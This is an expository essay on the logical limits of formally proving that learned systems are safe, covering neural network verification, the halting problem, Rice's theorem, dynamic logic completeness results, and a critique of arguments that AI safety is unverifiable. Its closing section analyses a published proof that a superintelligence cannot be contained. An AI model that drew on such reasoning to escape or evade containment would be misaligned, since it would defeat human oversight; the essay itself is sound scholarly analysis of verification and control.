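# Decidability limits on proving that learned systems are safe

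## Safety properties, programs and degrees of undecidability

Formal verification uses mathematics to try to prove that a program behaves as it should on every possible input. Computer scientists developed its methods for hand-written programs and later extended them to neural networks, whose behaviour is learned. These methods have logical limits. For some classes of yes-or-no questions about programs, no algorithm can answer every question in the class, and no finite set of axioms and rules can prove every true statement of program correctness. Some authors conclude that the safety of AI systems cannot be proved. Others reply that the theorems concern all programs and do not rule out a proof about one trained network, or that the resources required and the difficulty of specifying "safe" become obstacles long before the logical limits do.

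Who is right depends on what kind of program a network is and on the degree to which questions about its safety are undecidable.

### Networks, safety properties and certificates

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from parameters set by training. The simplest kind is the feed-forward ReLU network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a neural network as a directed acyclic graph, which is a finite set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Input nodes pass on real numbers, and every other node applies a fixed function to the numbers it receives. In a feed-forward ReLU network, that function is either affine or the rectified linear unit. An affine function multiplies each input by a constant, adds the results, and adds one more constant, with all the constants chosen by training. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) =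 max(0, z), returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

Since the graph has no cycles, the network does the same amount of work on every input and then stops. Albarghouthi points out that a recurrent network, which reads sequences such as sentences, loops once per item in the sequence, so the number of rounds is known before the network runs.

A safety property is a statement that no run of the system reaches a specified bad state or output. For a network, it usually pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. One of Albarghouthi's examples, from work by Katz and colleagues in 2017, concerns a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The property is that if the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft itself is fast,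 then the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. A single counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, is enough to disprove the property. Testing inputs one by one cannot prove it, because infinitely many always remain.

Establishing that a system has a given property requires a certificate, which is a finite, machine-checkable proof that it does. A formal proof is a list of formulas in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, each entry is an instance of an axiom, a premise, or a consequence of earlier entries by a rule. A machine can routinely check such a list entry by entry. A program can also search for a proof by generating every finite list in order of length and checking each one. It will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever without reporting that there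 is none. Deciding a class of questions requires more than such a search. A class is decidable when there is one algorithm that halts with the right answer on every question in it.

### A small network and its proof

Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

It has one input, two ReLU nodes, and an output node that subtracts. Its graph is flat at 0, climbs to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and is flat from there on. The safety property is 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 for every real x. The proof takes three cases:

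- If x ≤ 0, then x and x − 1 are both at most 0, both ReLUs return 0, and f(x) = 0.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(x − 1) = 0, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1 by assumption.
- If x ≥ 1, then f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Every real number falls under at least one case, so the proof is complete. A few lines can cover infinitely many inputs because f is piecewise linear, meaning that the real line splits into finitely many intervals and a single linear formula gives the output on each. If the property had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, the middle case would have failed and yielded a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

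### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program P eventually halts when run on a given input x. No algorithm answers this correctly for every pair (P, x).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm H could decide, for every pair of a program and an input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H on the pair (p, p). If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "does not halt", D halts. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs for the pair (D, D). H is therefore wrong about that pair, so no such algorithm exists.

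(Textbooks tend to credit this to Alan Turing, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes some that do. The usual reference is to his paper of 1936, as Lucas notes in *The origins of the halting problem* (2021), but Turing worked there with neighbouring problems, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The name "halting problem" came from Martin Davis in the 1950s.)

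The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all pairs, but a proof for one particular pair may still be possible. The decision problem for a single pair is trivial, because either a procedure that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "does not halt" is correct, though we may not know which. "Undecidable" therefore applies only to an infinite class of questions, not to whether a particular trained network has a particular property. In 1949, Turing published a proof that a particular program for the factorial function always halts with the right answer. He proved a lemma for each instruction and joined the lemmas together, and Albarghouthi remarks that program proofs still follow that style.

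### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that undecidability extends beyond halting to many other properties of programs. He wrote about sets of numbers that a program can list, but the version now standard in computer science concerns the function a program computes, which is undefined on any input where the program fails to halt. Let S be a property of such functions that some computable function has and another lacks. Then no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and decide whether the function the program computes has S. The theorem does not apply to properties of the text itself, such as containing an if-statement, which is easy to decide.

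To prove this, suppose an algorithm A decides S. Assume that the function that is undefined everywhere lacks S (if it has S, the same argument works for "not S"). Let b be a program whose function has S. For any program P and input x, we can write a program T that, on input y, first runs P on x and then runs b on y. If P halts on x, T computes the same function as b and has S. If P does not halt on x, T never outputs anything and lacks S. Running A on the text of T would therefore decide whether P halts on x, which no algorithm can do for every P and x.

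The theorem covers the property "never outputs a number outside the range 0 to 1". A program that always outputs 2 lacks this property, and a program that never halts has it because it outputs nothing. Therefore, no algorithm can decide the property for all programs. This is consistent with the proof for f by the three cases above. Right after stating his result informally, Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

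The fact that networks always halt is not enough to explain why f was easy. Given P and x, let g(t) be 2 if P halts on x within t steps and 0 otherwise. We can compute g(t) by running P for t steps, so the program for g halts on every whole number t. But g stays within 0 to 1 exactly when P never halts on x, so an algorithm that decided this property even for always-halting programs would solve the halting problem. Rice reached the same conclusion for functions that are defined everywhere, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which need only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts.

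The difficulty depends on how the function is presented. If P halts on x at step k, then g(t) = 2f(t − k + 1) for every whole number t, so a network with two ReLUs also computes g, and its largest output is easy to read from the weights. Converting the program into a network is hard because it requires knowing k, or knowing that P never halts on x. Someone who already has the weights doesn't need to do this conversion.

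### How undecidable is a question?

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by the "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers over numbers that must come before a decidable test. Let programs work on integers, with one step at a time. The decidable test will be to run P on x for t steps and look at where it has got to. Then:

- "P halts on x" means: there exists a t such that P has halted on x by step t.
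- "P never reaches a bad state on any input" means: for all x and all t, P started on x is not in a bad state at step t.
- "P halts on every input" means: for all x there exists a t such that P has halted on x by step t.

Logicians call these levels Σ⁰₁, Π⁰₁ and Π⁰₂. Σ means that the statement begins with "there exists", and Π that it begins with "for all". The subscript counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers. The two "for all"s in the safety property make one block, since a single number can encode the pair x, t. Each of the three properties is as hard as any problem at its level, so rephrasing it cannot place it at a lower level.

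Σ⁰₁ questions are semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm a yes answer in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, running a program will eventually show that it halts if it does, but if it never halts, the wait never ends.

Safety is the reverse case. A search through all pairs (x, t) finds a counterexample in finite time if the program is unsafe, but it never ends if the program is safe, and no other search can confirm every safe program either. This also limits proofs. Suppose a proof system has axioms that a machine can list and proves only true statements. If it proved the safety of every safe program, one could search for counterexamples and proofs in parallel, and one of the two searches would always finish, which would decide an undecidable class. So some safe program has no safety proof in that system. The limit here does apply to a single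 program, but which program depends on the system, and a stronger system may well prove that one safe. To apply this result to a given network, one would have to show that the network is safe but that its verifiers' system cannot prove it, and f is plainly not such a network.

At Π⁰₂, the level of "halts on every input", no general procedure is sure to confirm every true case or to expose every false one. If P fails to halt on the input 17, that is a counterexample, but running P on 17 for any length of time cannot confirm that it runs forever. Individual programs can still be proved to terminate, as Turing's factorial program was.

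Π¹₁ lies above the whole hierarchy. Its statements begin with a "for all" that ranges over infinite sequences of numbers. An example is the statement that a program halts however its environment behaves, where the environment may feed it any integer at every step. The statement "for every real x, 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1" appears to have the same kind of quantifier, because a real number can be written as an infinite decimal expansion, but the proof took only three cases. Counting the quantifiers in a statement gives an upper bound on its difficulty, and for a special class of programs the true difficulty may be far below that bound.

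### Dynamic logic

To prove things about programs one needs a language in which programs and statements about them occur together. Dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in 1976, is such a language. A state assigns a value to each variable, and a program relates the states it can start in to the states it can halt in. For a program α and a statement φ about states,

- [α]φ means that after every halting run of α, φ holds;
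- ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of α halts with φ true.

The operators ⟨α⟩ and [α] can each be defined from the other using negation, since ⟨α⟩φ is equivalent to "not [α] not φ". Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn stress in *Dynamic Logic* that the two differ over halting. ⟨α⟩φ implies that α can halt, whereas [α]φ holds trivially if α never halts, so "[α] false" means that no run of α halts.

A program α is partially correct for a precondition φ and a postcondition ψ if, whenever it starts with φ true and halts, ψ is true when it halts. This is written φ → [α]ψ. The program is totally correct if it also halts whenever φ is true at the start, which for a deterministic program is written φ → ⟨α⟩ψ. Harel and colleagues show why the precondition matters using Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly replaces the pair (x, y) with (y, x mod y) until y is 0, then returns x. If x is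 negative and y is 0 at the start, the algorithm stops at once and returns a negative number, so it is not even partially correct when all integer inputs are allowed. It is totally correct if the precondition excludes negative inputs and the pair (0, 0). When an algorithm can test both φ and ψ, partial correctness over the integers is a Π⁰₁ question and total correctness is a Π⁰₂ question. The two notions coincide for a feed-forward network because it always halts.

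Dynamic logic builds its regular programs from basic steps, such as the assignment x := x + 1, and tests. The test φ? lets the run continue if φ is true and blocks it otherwise. Three constructs join the pieces:

- sequence, α ; β: do α, then β;
- choice, α ∪ β: do one or the other, without anything in the program to settle which;
- repetition, α*: do α some finite number of times, possibly none.

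These are the operations of regular expressions, and a finite automaton can describe the order in which the steps may occur. Choice and repetition leave more than one next step open but assign no probabilities. Tests take the freedom away again where a programmer wants an ordinary deterministic program:

```
if φ then α else β   =   (φ? ; α) ∪ ((not φ)? ; β)
while φ do α         =   (φ? ; α)* ; (not φ)?
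```

In the second line, the loop may stop after any number of rounds, but the closing test blocks every run that stops while φ is still true.

The running example needs only sequence and choice:

```
N  =  ( (x ≥ 0)? ; u := x      ∪   (x < 0)? ; u := 0 ) ;
      ( (x ≥ 1)? ; v := x − 1  ∪   (x < 1)? ; v := 0 ) ;
      y := u − v
```

Its safety property is [N](0 ≤ y ≤ 1), true in every state, whatever real number x holds. The axioms of dynamic logic let us take the program apart. [α ; β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ, [α ∪ β]φ to "[α]φ and [β]φ", and [ψ?]φ to ψ → φ, while an assignment amounts to substituting the new value into the statement that follows it. Apply these to N until no program is left, and four statements of plain arithmetic remain:

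```
x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1   →   0 ≤ x − (x − 1) ≤ 1
x ≥ 0 and x < 1   →   0 ≤ x − 0 ≤ 1
x < 0 and x ≥ 1   →   0 ≤ 0 − (x − 1) ≤ 1
x < 0 and x < 1   →   0 ≤ 0 − 0 ≤ 1
```

The third line is vacuously true because no x satisfies its premise. The other lines are the three cases of the earlier proof, which the choice construct has produced mechanically.

The axioms could eliminate N completely because it contains no repetition. If a network like N runs inside a loop, for example as a controller that repeatedly reads a sensor and acts, the program takes the form α*. Because α* may stop after any number of rounds, [α*]φ requires φ to hold after every round, which is what safety means for a system that keeps running. Unrolling this loop one round at a time never ends. Repetition, tests and a few integer variables that the program can increase and decrease by one are enough for regular programs to simulate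 any program, so the halting problem applies to them.

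## What dynamic logic proves about program correctness

The axioms used to break down N are not enough once a program contains repetition, so a proof system needs a further rule for α*. Pratt (1976), in *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic*, wanted two criteria for the truth of a statement about a program: a semantic one, which defines what the statement means, and an effective one, which a machine can apply. Harel, Meyer and Pratt (1978), in *Computability and Completeness in Logics of Programs*, following a preliminary report of 1977, worked out how closely the second can match the first, and so how good any rule for α* could be. The answer differs for termination, partial correctness and dynamic logic as a whole, and the three do not rank in the order the arithmetical hierarchy would suggest.

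### Every meaning, or one domain

What dynamic logic can prove about a program depends on whether the basic operations have a fixed meaning. In uninterpreted reasoning, a symbol such as + or ≤ may stand for any function or relation on any set of objects. A statement is valid only if it is true under every such interpretation and in every state. Interpreted reasoning fixes one domain in advance, such as the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … with their usual arithmetic.

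A statement about programs can be valid in the first, much more demanding sense. Harel and colleagues give an example with two operations, here named "step" and "back", where "back" undoes "step":

```
y = z  and  (for all x: back(step(x)) = x)
   →  [while p(y) do y := step(y)] ⟨while y ≠ z do y := back(y)⟩ true
```

If the first loop halts, it has applied "step" to z some number of times, and applying "back" enough times must lead to z again. This holds for numbers, strings or anything else, and for any test p. By contrast, "x := x + 1 ; x := x − 1 leaves x as it was" is true over the integers but not valid, because an uninterpreted statement doesn't specify how + and − are related.

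The natural comparison is with first-order logic, whose formulas use "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", with the last two ranging over the objects of the domain. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order formula has a finite proof. Validity in first-order logic is therefore semi-decidable, but Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that it is not decidable. Dynamic logic adds programs to the language, which raises the question of whether every valid statement about programs also has a proof.

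### A loop as an infinite list of paths

A program can be flattened into a list of straight paths, called computation sequences. Harel and colleagues define a computation sequence as a finite string of basic steps and tests that a halting run could follow, judging only by the program's text. The program N has four, one for each combination of its two choices. One of them starts with the test x < 0 and later contains the test x ≥ 1. No run ever follows this sequence, but it still belongs to the list.

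A loop has infinitely many sequences. For the countdown loop "while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 1", they begin

```
(x = 0)?
(x ≠ 0)? ; x := x − 1 ; (x = 0)?
(x ≠ 0)? ; x := x − 1 ; (x ≠ 0)? ; x := x − 1 ; (x = 0)?
```

and continue with one more round each time. A single sequence σ contains no choice and no repetition, so the axioms can eliminate it and leave a first-order formula. Under [σ] the tests become premises, and under ⟨σ⟩ they become things to establish. Take the second sequence above and a postcondition φ(x). Then [σ]φ amounts to "if x ≠ 0 and x − 1 = 0, then φ(x − 1)", while ⟨σ⟩φ amounts to "x ≠ 0 and x − 1 = 0 and φ(x − 1)".

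For the whole program α, [α]φ is true when [σ]φ is true for every sequence σ of α, and ⟨α⟩φ is true when ⟨σ⟩φ is true for at least one. So [α]φ is an infinite "and" of first-order formulas, and ⟨α⟩φ is an infinite "or". First-order logic allows neither because its formulas are finite.

If α has no repetition, the list of sequences is finite and both statements are ordinary first-order formulas. Harel and colleagues therefore remark that loop-free programs add no expressive power to first-order logic. This is why N turned into four lines of arithmetic. The difficulties described below all come from programs that loop.

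### Termination has a complete proof system

Let φ and ψ be first-order formulas and let α be a program. A termination assertion φ → ⟨α⟩ψ means that whenever φ is true at the start, some run of α halts with ψ true. This is total correctness if α is deterministic, but it is weaker if α is nondeterministic, because other runs may never halt or may halt with ψ false.

The set of valid termination assertions is semi-decidable. The proof uses the compactness of first-order logic, which means that if infinitely many formulas cannot all be true together, then some finite number of them cannot either.

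1. Write D₁, D₂, D₃, … for the first-order formulas that ⟨σ⟩ψ yields as σ runs through the sequences of α. The assertion ⟨α⟩ψ is valid exactly when, under every reading and in every state, at least one of the D's is true.
2. Put differently, "not D₁", "not D₂", "not D₃" and so on cannot all be true together.
3. By compactness, some finite number of these negations already cannot all be true together. So for some n, the ordinary first-order formula "D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ" is valid.
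4. By Gödel's theorem, that formula has a finite proof.

A program can therefore search through all pairs of a number n and a candidate proof. It will find a working pair if ⟨α⟩ψ is valid and search forever otherwise. The same search works with a precondition φ, which is added to the finite formula as a premise, so validity is in Σ⁰₁. It is also as hard as any Σ⁰₁ problem, because first-order validity is that hard and ⟨α⟩ψ is equivalent to ψ when α does nothing.

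Since the valid termination assertions are semi-decidable, some proof system must prove exactly those assertions. Harel and colleagues present a compact one whose axioms are the valid first-order formulas, the valid formulas of propositional dynamic logic (which represents basic steps as letters with no fixed meaning and covers only how programs combine), and one axiom for assignment. Its only rule is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The result also holds for much richer programming languages. Meyer and Mitchell, in *Axiomatic Definability and Completeness for Recursive Programs*, treat a language with local variables and nondeterministic procedures that can call themselves, and describe termination assertions as "more tractable technically" than partial correctness.

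The drawback of this good behaviour is that validity is such a strong requirement. Step 3 above implies that if a deterministic program halts under every interpretation of its operations, then finitely many paths cover all its runs. The number of steps therefore has a fixed bound that holds for every domain and input, and the program's loop could be replaced by a fixed number of unrolled iterations.

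This excludes even the countdown loop, which halts on every whole number but has no such ceiling, because larger inputs take longer. So some reading must make it run forever. For example, it never halts if x ranges over all the integers and starts at −1. "The countdown loop halts" is therefore true of the whole numbers but not valid, and the complete proof system rightly fails to prove it.

### Partial correctness has none

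Partial correctness assertions have the form φ → [α]ψ, again with φ and ψ first-order. Safety properties of programs that produce an output usually take this form. Harel, Meyer and Pratt proved that deciding whether such an assertion is valid is Π⁰₂-complete, which means the problem is in the class Π⁰₂ and is as hard as any other problem in it.

The upper bound follows from the list of paths. [α]ψ is valid when, for every sequence σ of α, the first-order formula from [σ]ψ is valid. By Gödel's completeness theorem, each of those formulas is valid exactly when it has a proof. So "[α]ψ is valid" is equivalent to saying that for every sequence σ there exists a proof of the formula from [σ]ψ. Whether a given list of lines is such a proof is decidable, so the statement has the form "for all, there exists". Compactness does not help, because it can reduce an infinite "or" to a finite one but not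 an infinite "and".

To prove that checking the validity of partial correctness assertions is Π⁰₂-hard, we can reduce a known Π⁰₂-complete problem to it, namely whether a given machine M halts on every whole number. The following sketch constructs a partial correctness assertion that is valid exactly when M does.

Suppose for brevity that M has two registers, each holding a whole number, and a numbered list of instructions. The assertion uses a constant 0, a function symbol s, which we think of as "add one", and for each line i a relation symbol Rᵢ. We think of Rᵢ(x, a, b) as "M, started on x, at some point reaches line i with a and b in its registers". Let A be a first-order formula that describes M, one clause per fact, each holding for all x, a and b:

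- M starts at line 1 with its input in the first register: R₁(x, x, 0).
- If line 3 adds one to the first register and moves on, then R₃(x, a, b) → R₄(x, s(a), b).
- If line 5 jumps to line 9 when the first register is 0, and otherwise subtracts one and goes to line 6, then R₅(x, 0, b) → R₉(x, 0, b) and R₅(x, s(a), b) → R₆(x, a, b).

More registers would only lengthen the clauses. Now take the program and postcondition

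```
α  =  x := 0 ; (x := s(x))*
ψ  =  A → there exist a and b such that R_end(x, a, b)
```

where R_end belongs to the line at which M halts. The program does nothing but count up from 0 and stop whenever it likes.

Suppose M halts on every whole number. Any run of α that halts leaves x equal to the term for some whole number n, such as 0, s(0) or s(s(0)). M halts on n after finitely many steps, so applying the clauses of A once per step gives R_end(x, a, b) for some a and b. This holds under every interpretation that makes A true, so [α]ψ is valid.

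Suppose instead that M runs forever on some n. We can interpret s as "add one" on the ordinary whole numbers and give each Rᵢ its intended meaning. Then A is true, M never reaches its last line from n, and some run of α stops with x = n. So ψ fails after that run, and [α]ψ is not valid.

An algorithm that could confirm every valid partial correctness assertion could therefore confirm that a machine halts on all inputs whenever it does, and no algorithm can do this. The theorems of any proof system with listable axioms and finite proofs are semi-decidable, so no such system proves exactly the valid partial correctness assertions. A search also cannot find every invalid assertion. Refuting [α]ψ requires finding a path σ and showing that a first-order formula is not valid, and that formula may fail only on infinite domains, which no search can go through.

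The difficulty depends little on how complicated the program is. Harel (1978), in *Logics of Programs*, credits the theorem to Meyer and Pratt and notes that it already holds when the only program allowed is one short counting loop like α. It also holds for programs given by any set of sequences that a machine can list, even if choosing the next step takes the full power of a Turing machine. The theorem does not depend on the loop's freedom to stop at any time. It also holds for the deterministic program "x := 0 ; while x ≠ y do x := s(x)", which stops at whatever number is given as the input y.

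Harel reports that the problem is easier when the postcondition contains no existential quantifier. ψ contains one, "there exist a and b", to express that M eventually reaches its last line. Without existential quantifiers, an algorithm can decide whether any given path yields a valid formula. The definition of validity then no longer needs the clause "there exists a proof", and validity becomes a Π⁰₁ question. A condition such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 has no quantifiers, so it falls under this easier case. There is still no complete proof system for this case, but a search can eventually find every invalid assertion.

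### The cost of assuming that a program has halted

Over the integers, with conditions that an algorithm can test, safety ranks lower in the arithmetical hierarchy than halting on every input. At the uninterpreted level, the order is reversed. Negation turns each operator into the other, but the two validity questions can still differ in difficulty because validity requires truth under every interpretation. [α]φ is valid when ⟨α⟩(not φ) is true nowhere, which is a stronger condition than ⟨α⟩(not φ) failing to be valid.

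The reversal occurs because a termination assertion claims that the program halts, while a partial correctness assertion assumes that it has halted. A proof can support the claim by exhibiting finitely many paths, but the assumption is stronger than any first-order formula can express. For example, if the counting loop has stopped, then x is 0 or some finite number of steps from 0, and first-order logic cannot express "some finite number of steps".

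Harel and colleagues illustrate the point with an infinite set of statements. It contains the statement that the loop "while p(x) do x := f(x)" halts, where f is now any function symbol, together with p(x), p(f(x)), p(f(f(x))) and so on. These cannot all be true, because the loop would never halt if p held at every step. Yet any finite number of them can be true together, if p fails late enough. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound finitary rules can derive the contradiction. Compactness, on which the positive result for termination depended, therefore fails once statements about halting are allowed as premises.

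Floyd–Hoare logic is an older set of rules for partial correctness, which dynamic logic absorbed. The rules cannot prove every true assertion, but they prove enough to distinguish any two uninterpreted while programs that are not equivalent. *Floyd-Hoare Logic Defines Semantics* (Meyer, 1986) proved this, settling a question left open by *Axiomatic Definitions of Programming Languages* (Meyer and Halpern, 1980). If two such programs behave differently under some interpretation, the rules prove something about one that they do not prove about the other.

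### The full logic lies above the arithmetical hierarchy

Dynamic logic also allows quantifiers in front of programs, and programs inside the statements that follow other programs. Harel, Meyer and Pratt found that validity for this full language is Π¹₁-complete. One extra quantifier is enough to reach Π¹₁. Harel, who credits the result to Meyer, lists assertions of the form "there exists y such that [α]φ", with φ first-order, among the cases that already reach this level.

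The reason is that dynamic logic can describe the whole numbers exactly. For the counting loop α above, the formula "for every y, ⟨α⟩(x = y)" means that counting up from 0 eventually reaches every object in the domain. Let E be a first-order formula stating that 0 is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication obey their usual step-by-step rules. Any domain that satisfies both formulas is an exact copy of the whole numbers. No set of first-order formulas can guarantee this, since any set that is true of the whole numbers is also true of larger domains with extra elements that counting from 0 never reaches.

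Now add a function symbol g about which nothing is assumed, and let B be any formula of arithmetic that mentions g. The statement "if E holds and counting reaches everything, then B" is valid exactly when B is true for every function g from whole numbers to whole numbers. Such a function is an infinite sequence g(0), g(1), g(2), …, so this is a "for all" over infinite sequences, and every Π¹₁ statement can take this form. A little rearrangement gives the single quantifier in front:

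```
there exists y such that [α](x ≠ y  or  E fails  or  B)
```

Either the counting loop misses some y, or E is false, or B holds.

Validity is also no harder than Π¹₁. If a formula of dynamic logic fails anywhere, it fails in some domain whose elements can be numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and an infinite sequence of numbers can encode such a domain and its operations. A formula is therefore valid exactly when it is true in every domain that such a sequence encodes. Harel adds that the bound still holds for variants with richer tests or a step that gives a variable an arbitrary value.

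A complete proof system exists even at this level, but not all of its proofs are finite. Harel and colleagues include a rule with infinitely many premises: from φ → [αⁿ]ψ for every n, where αⁿ means α repeated exactly n times, infer φ → [α*]ψ. The rule is sound, and with it the system proves every valid formula. But a derivation that uses the rule is infinite, so no machine could finish checking it line by line, and it can't serve as a certificate.

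### Over the whole numbers

People who verify real programs know what the programs' operations mean. According to Harel and colleagues, almost any task of verifying an actual program belongs to the interpreted level, where the domain is fixed.

Over the whole numbers, adding programs to first-order logic does not let it express anything new. A method that goes back to Gödel encodes a finite sequence of numbers as a single number, from which addition and multiplication can recover each entry. Since a halting run of α* passes through a finite sequence of states, "some run of α* ends with φ true" can be translated as "some number encodes a sequence of states that starts with the current state, goes from each state to the next by a run of α, and ends in a state where φ is true". A machine can carry out the translation, though Harel and colleagues concede that the resulting formulas are unwieldy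 and look little like the originals.

When the domain is fixed and an algorithm can test the program's conditions, partial correctness drops from Π⁰₂ to Π⁰₁, because we can run the program instead of searching for a proof. Termination rises from Σ⁰₁ to Π⁰₂. The compactness argument depended on letting the domain vary, so it no longer applies. The countdown loop now correctly counts as terminating, although no fixed number of rounds is enough for every input.

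A single program of this kind can defeat mathematicians without any help from undecidability. Harel and colleagues give the example

```
while x > 1 do if even(x) then x := x/2 else x := 3x + 1
```

and ask whether it halts for every positive whole number x. When they wrote, the question had been open for more than sixty years.

If pre- and postconditions may be arbitrary first-order formulas, the difficulty comes from the specification, even for a program α that does nothing. For this α, [α]φ is true exactly when φ is, so the true partial correctness statements include every truth of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, which places that set above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Dynamic logic over the whole numbers is no harder, because each of its statements translates back into arithmetic. Its truths form a hyperarithmetical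 set, which lies beyond the arithmetical hierarchy but below Π¹₁-complete problems.

| Question | Level | Complete proof system with finite proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid under every meaning of the operations** | | |
| Correctness of programs without repetition | Σ⁰₁-complete | Yes |
| Termination assertions, φ → ⟨α⟩ψ | Σ⁰₁-complete | Yes |
| Partial correctness, φ → [α]ψ | Π⁰₂-complete | No |
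| All of dynamic logic | Π¹₁-complete | No |
| **True over the whole numbers** | | |
| Partial correctness, conditions an algorithm can test | Π⁰₁-complete | No |
| Halting on every input | Π⁰₂-complete | No |
| All of dynamic logic, or partial correctness with any first-order conditions | Hyperarithmetical, not arithmetical | No |

In the upper half, φ and ψ are first-order formulas. For the last row, the usual remedy is to take every true first-order statement about the domain as an axiom. Finite proofs then suffice, which logicians call relative completeness.

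### What the theorems range over

Each row of the table concerns an infinite class of statements. In the upper half, each statement must hold under every meaning of its operations, so the upper half is a poor guide to networks. For example, the safety property of N, [N](0 ≤ y ≤ 1), fails if the minus sign is read as multiplication and everything else keeps its usual meaning. At x = 2, the program then sets u to 2, v to 2 × 1 = 2 and y to 2 × 2 = 4. The property is therefore not valid in the uninterpreted sense, but N uses ordinary subtraction, so its proof could rely on the fact that x − (x − 1) = 1. The Π⁰₂ result is the best-known statement that partial correctness has no complete proof system, but it concerns validity under every meaning of the operations, which someone certifying a network has no reason to establish.

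The lower half comes closer, since it fixes the domain. But it still covers all programs that whole-number arithmetic can express, and the proofs of hardness depend on programs that simulate arbitrary machines. Fixing the program doesn't always remove the hardness either. Harel's version of the partial correctness theorem uses one short loop and varies the postcondition, which encodes the description of an arbitrary machine. Similarly, questions about a single interpreter, which runs whatever program text it receives as input, form an undecidable class when the input varies.

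A certificate for one trained network requires a proof about one program, one domain and one specification, and no row of the table settles whether that proof exists. If a developer promises a tool that will decide safety for every system of some kind, whether such a tool can work depends on which programs that class contains.

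## The view that undecidability rules out certifying safety over all inputs

The most pessimistic view holds that the class of systems to be verified includes every program, because a generally capable AI system must be able to compute whatever any program can. Whether such a system is safe depends on its behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies to properties of behaviour. So no verifier that always gives an answer can be both sound (it never passes an unsafe system) and complete (it passes every safe one). Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, that "proofs of 100% guarantees of safety cannot ever be obtained". They attribute this to the limits of deductive systems and to our ignorance of the axioms of the physical world in which an AI system acts.

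The premises support the claim that every verifier fails to certify some safe system. The conclusion is the much stronger claim that there is a safe system no verifier can certify, or even that no verifier can certify any safe system. Some authors argue only for the weaker claim. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Foundations of Science), argue that no method can verify all software, and they concede that probably no working scientist in the field is trying to find one. The papers below try in different ways to prove more than this.

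### The regress of verifiers

The term "unverifiability" for this limit comes from Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), a version of which appeared in Physica Scripta in 2017. His main argument is that we can trust a proof only as far as we trust whatever checked it. The checker, whether a person, a program or hardware, may be faulty, so something else has to check it. The chain typically ends with a single person, whose workings nobody can verify, so confidence can rise with each check but never reaches certainty. This argument has little to do with undecidability. Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem appear in a list of further obstacles, along with hardware failures and a 200-terabyte computer proof. Yampolskiy also mentions Gödel's theorem as a limit on verifiers that check themselves.

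On AI, Yampolskiy quotes David Jilk, who wrote that "there cannot be a general automated procedure" for verifying that an agent absolutely obeys a given set of rules. He then argues that AI cannot be verified, because an AI system could serve as a verifier and verifiers cannot be verified.

The regress applies to every proof in mathematics, including the three cases that settled the small network f. It is a good reason to keep proof checkers short and to run several independent ones. But the regress affects only how far anyone should trust the program that checked a certificate, not whether a certificate exists for the network. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also milder than the word "unverifiable" suggests, since he expects probabilistic methods to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

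### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, do rely on undecidability. The peer-reviewed Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper, and the authors had posted a preprint of it in 2016. They consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human being, and ask whether a control program could stop it from acting whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise. Such a program needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D harms anyone. They prove that no such procedure exists:

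1. Suppose Harm(R, D) always halts with the right answer, for every program R and every input D.
2. Let HarmHumans() be an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Write a program HaltHarm whose input is a pair (T, I), where T is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a program) and I is an input for it. HaltHarm first runs T on I and then executes HarmHumans().
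4. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when it gets as far as HarmHumans(), which happens exactly when T halts on I.
5. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) tells us whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do that for every pair, so Harm does not exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends its argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine can run, and that its language contains HarmHumans(). The paper concludes that containment is incomputable.

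The reduction is correct, but it concerns a different question from safety over all inputs. HaltHarm is one fixed program, and the reduction shows that no algorithm can decide which of its inputs lead to harm. HaltHarm is easily shown to be unsafe over all inputs, because any T that halts gives a counterexample, so a sensible verifier would reject it. Still, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe on all inputs. This follows from the construction behind Rice's theorem, which gives each pair (T, I) its own program that ignores its input, runs T on I and then executes HarmHumans().

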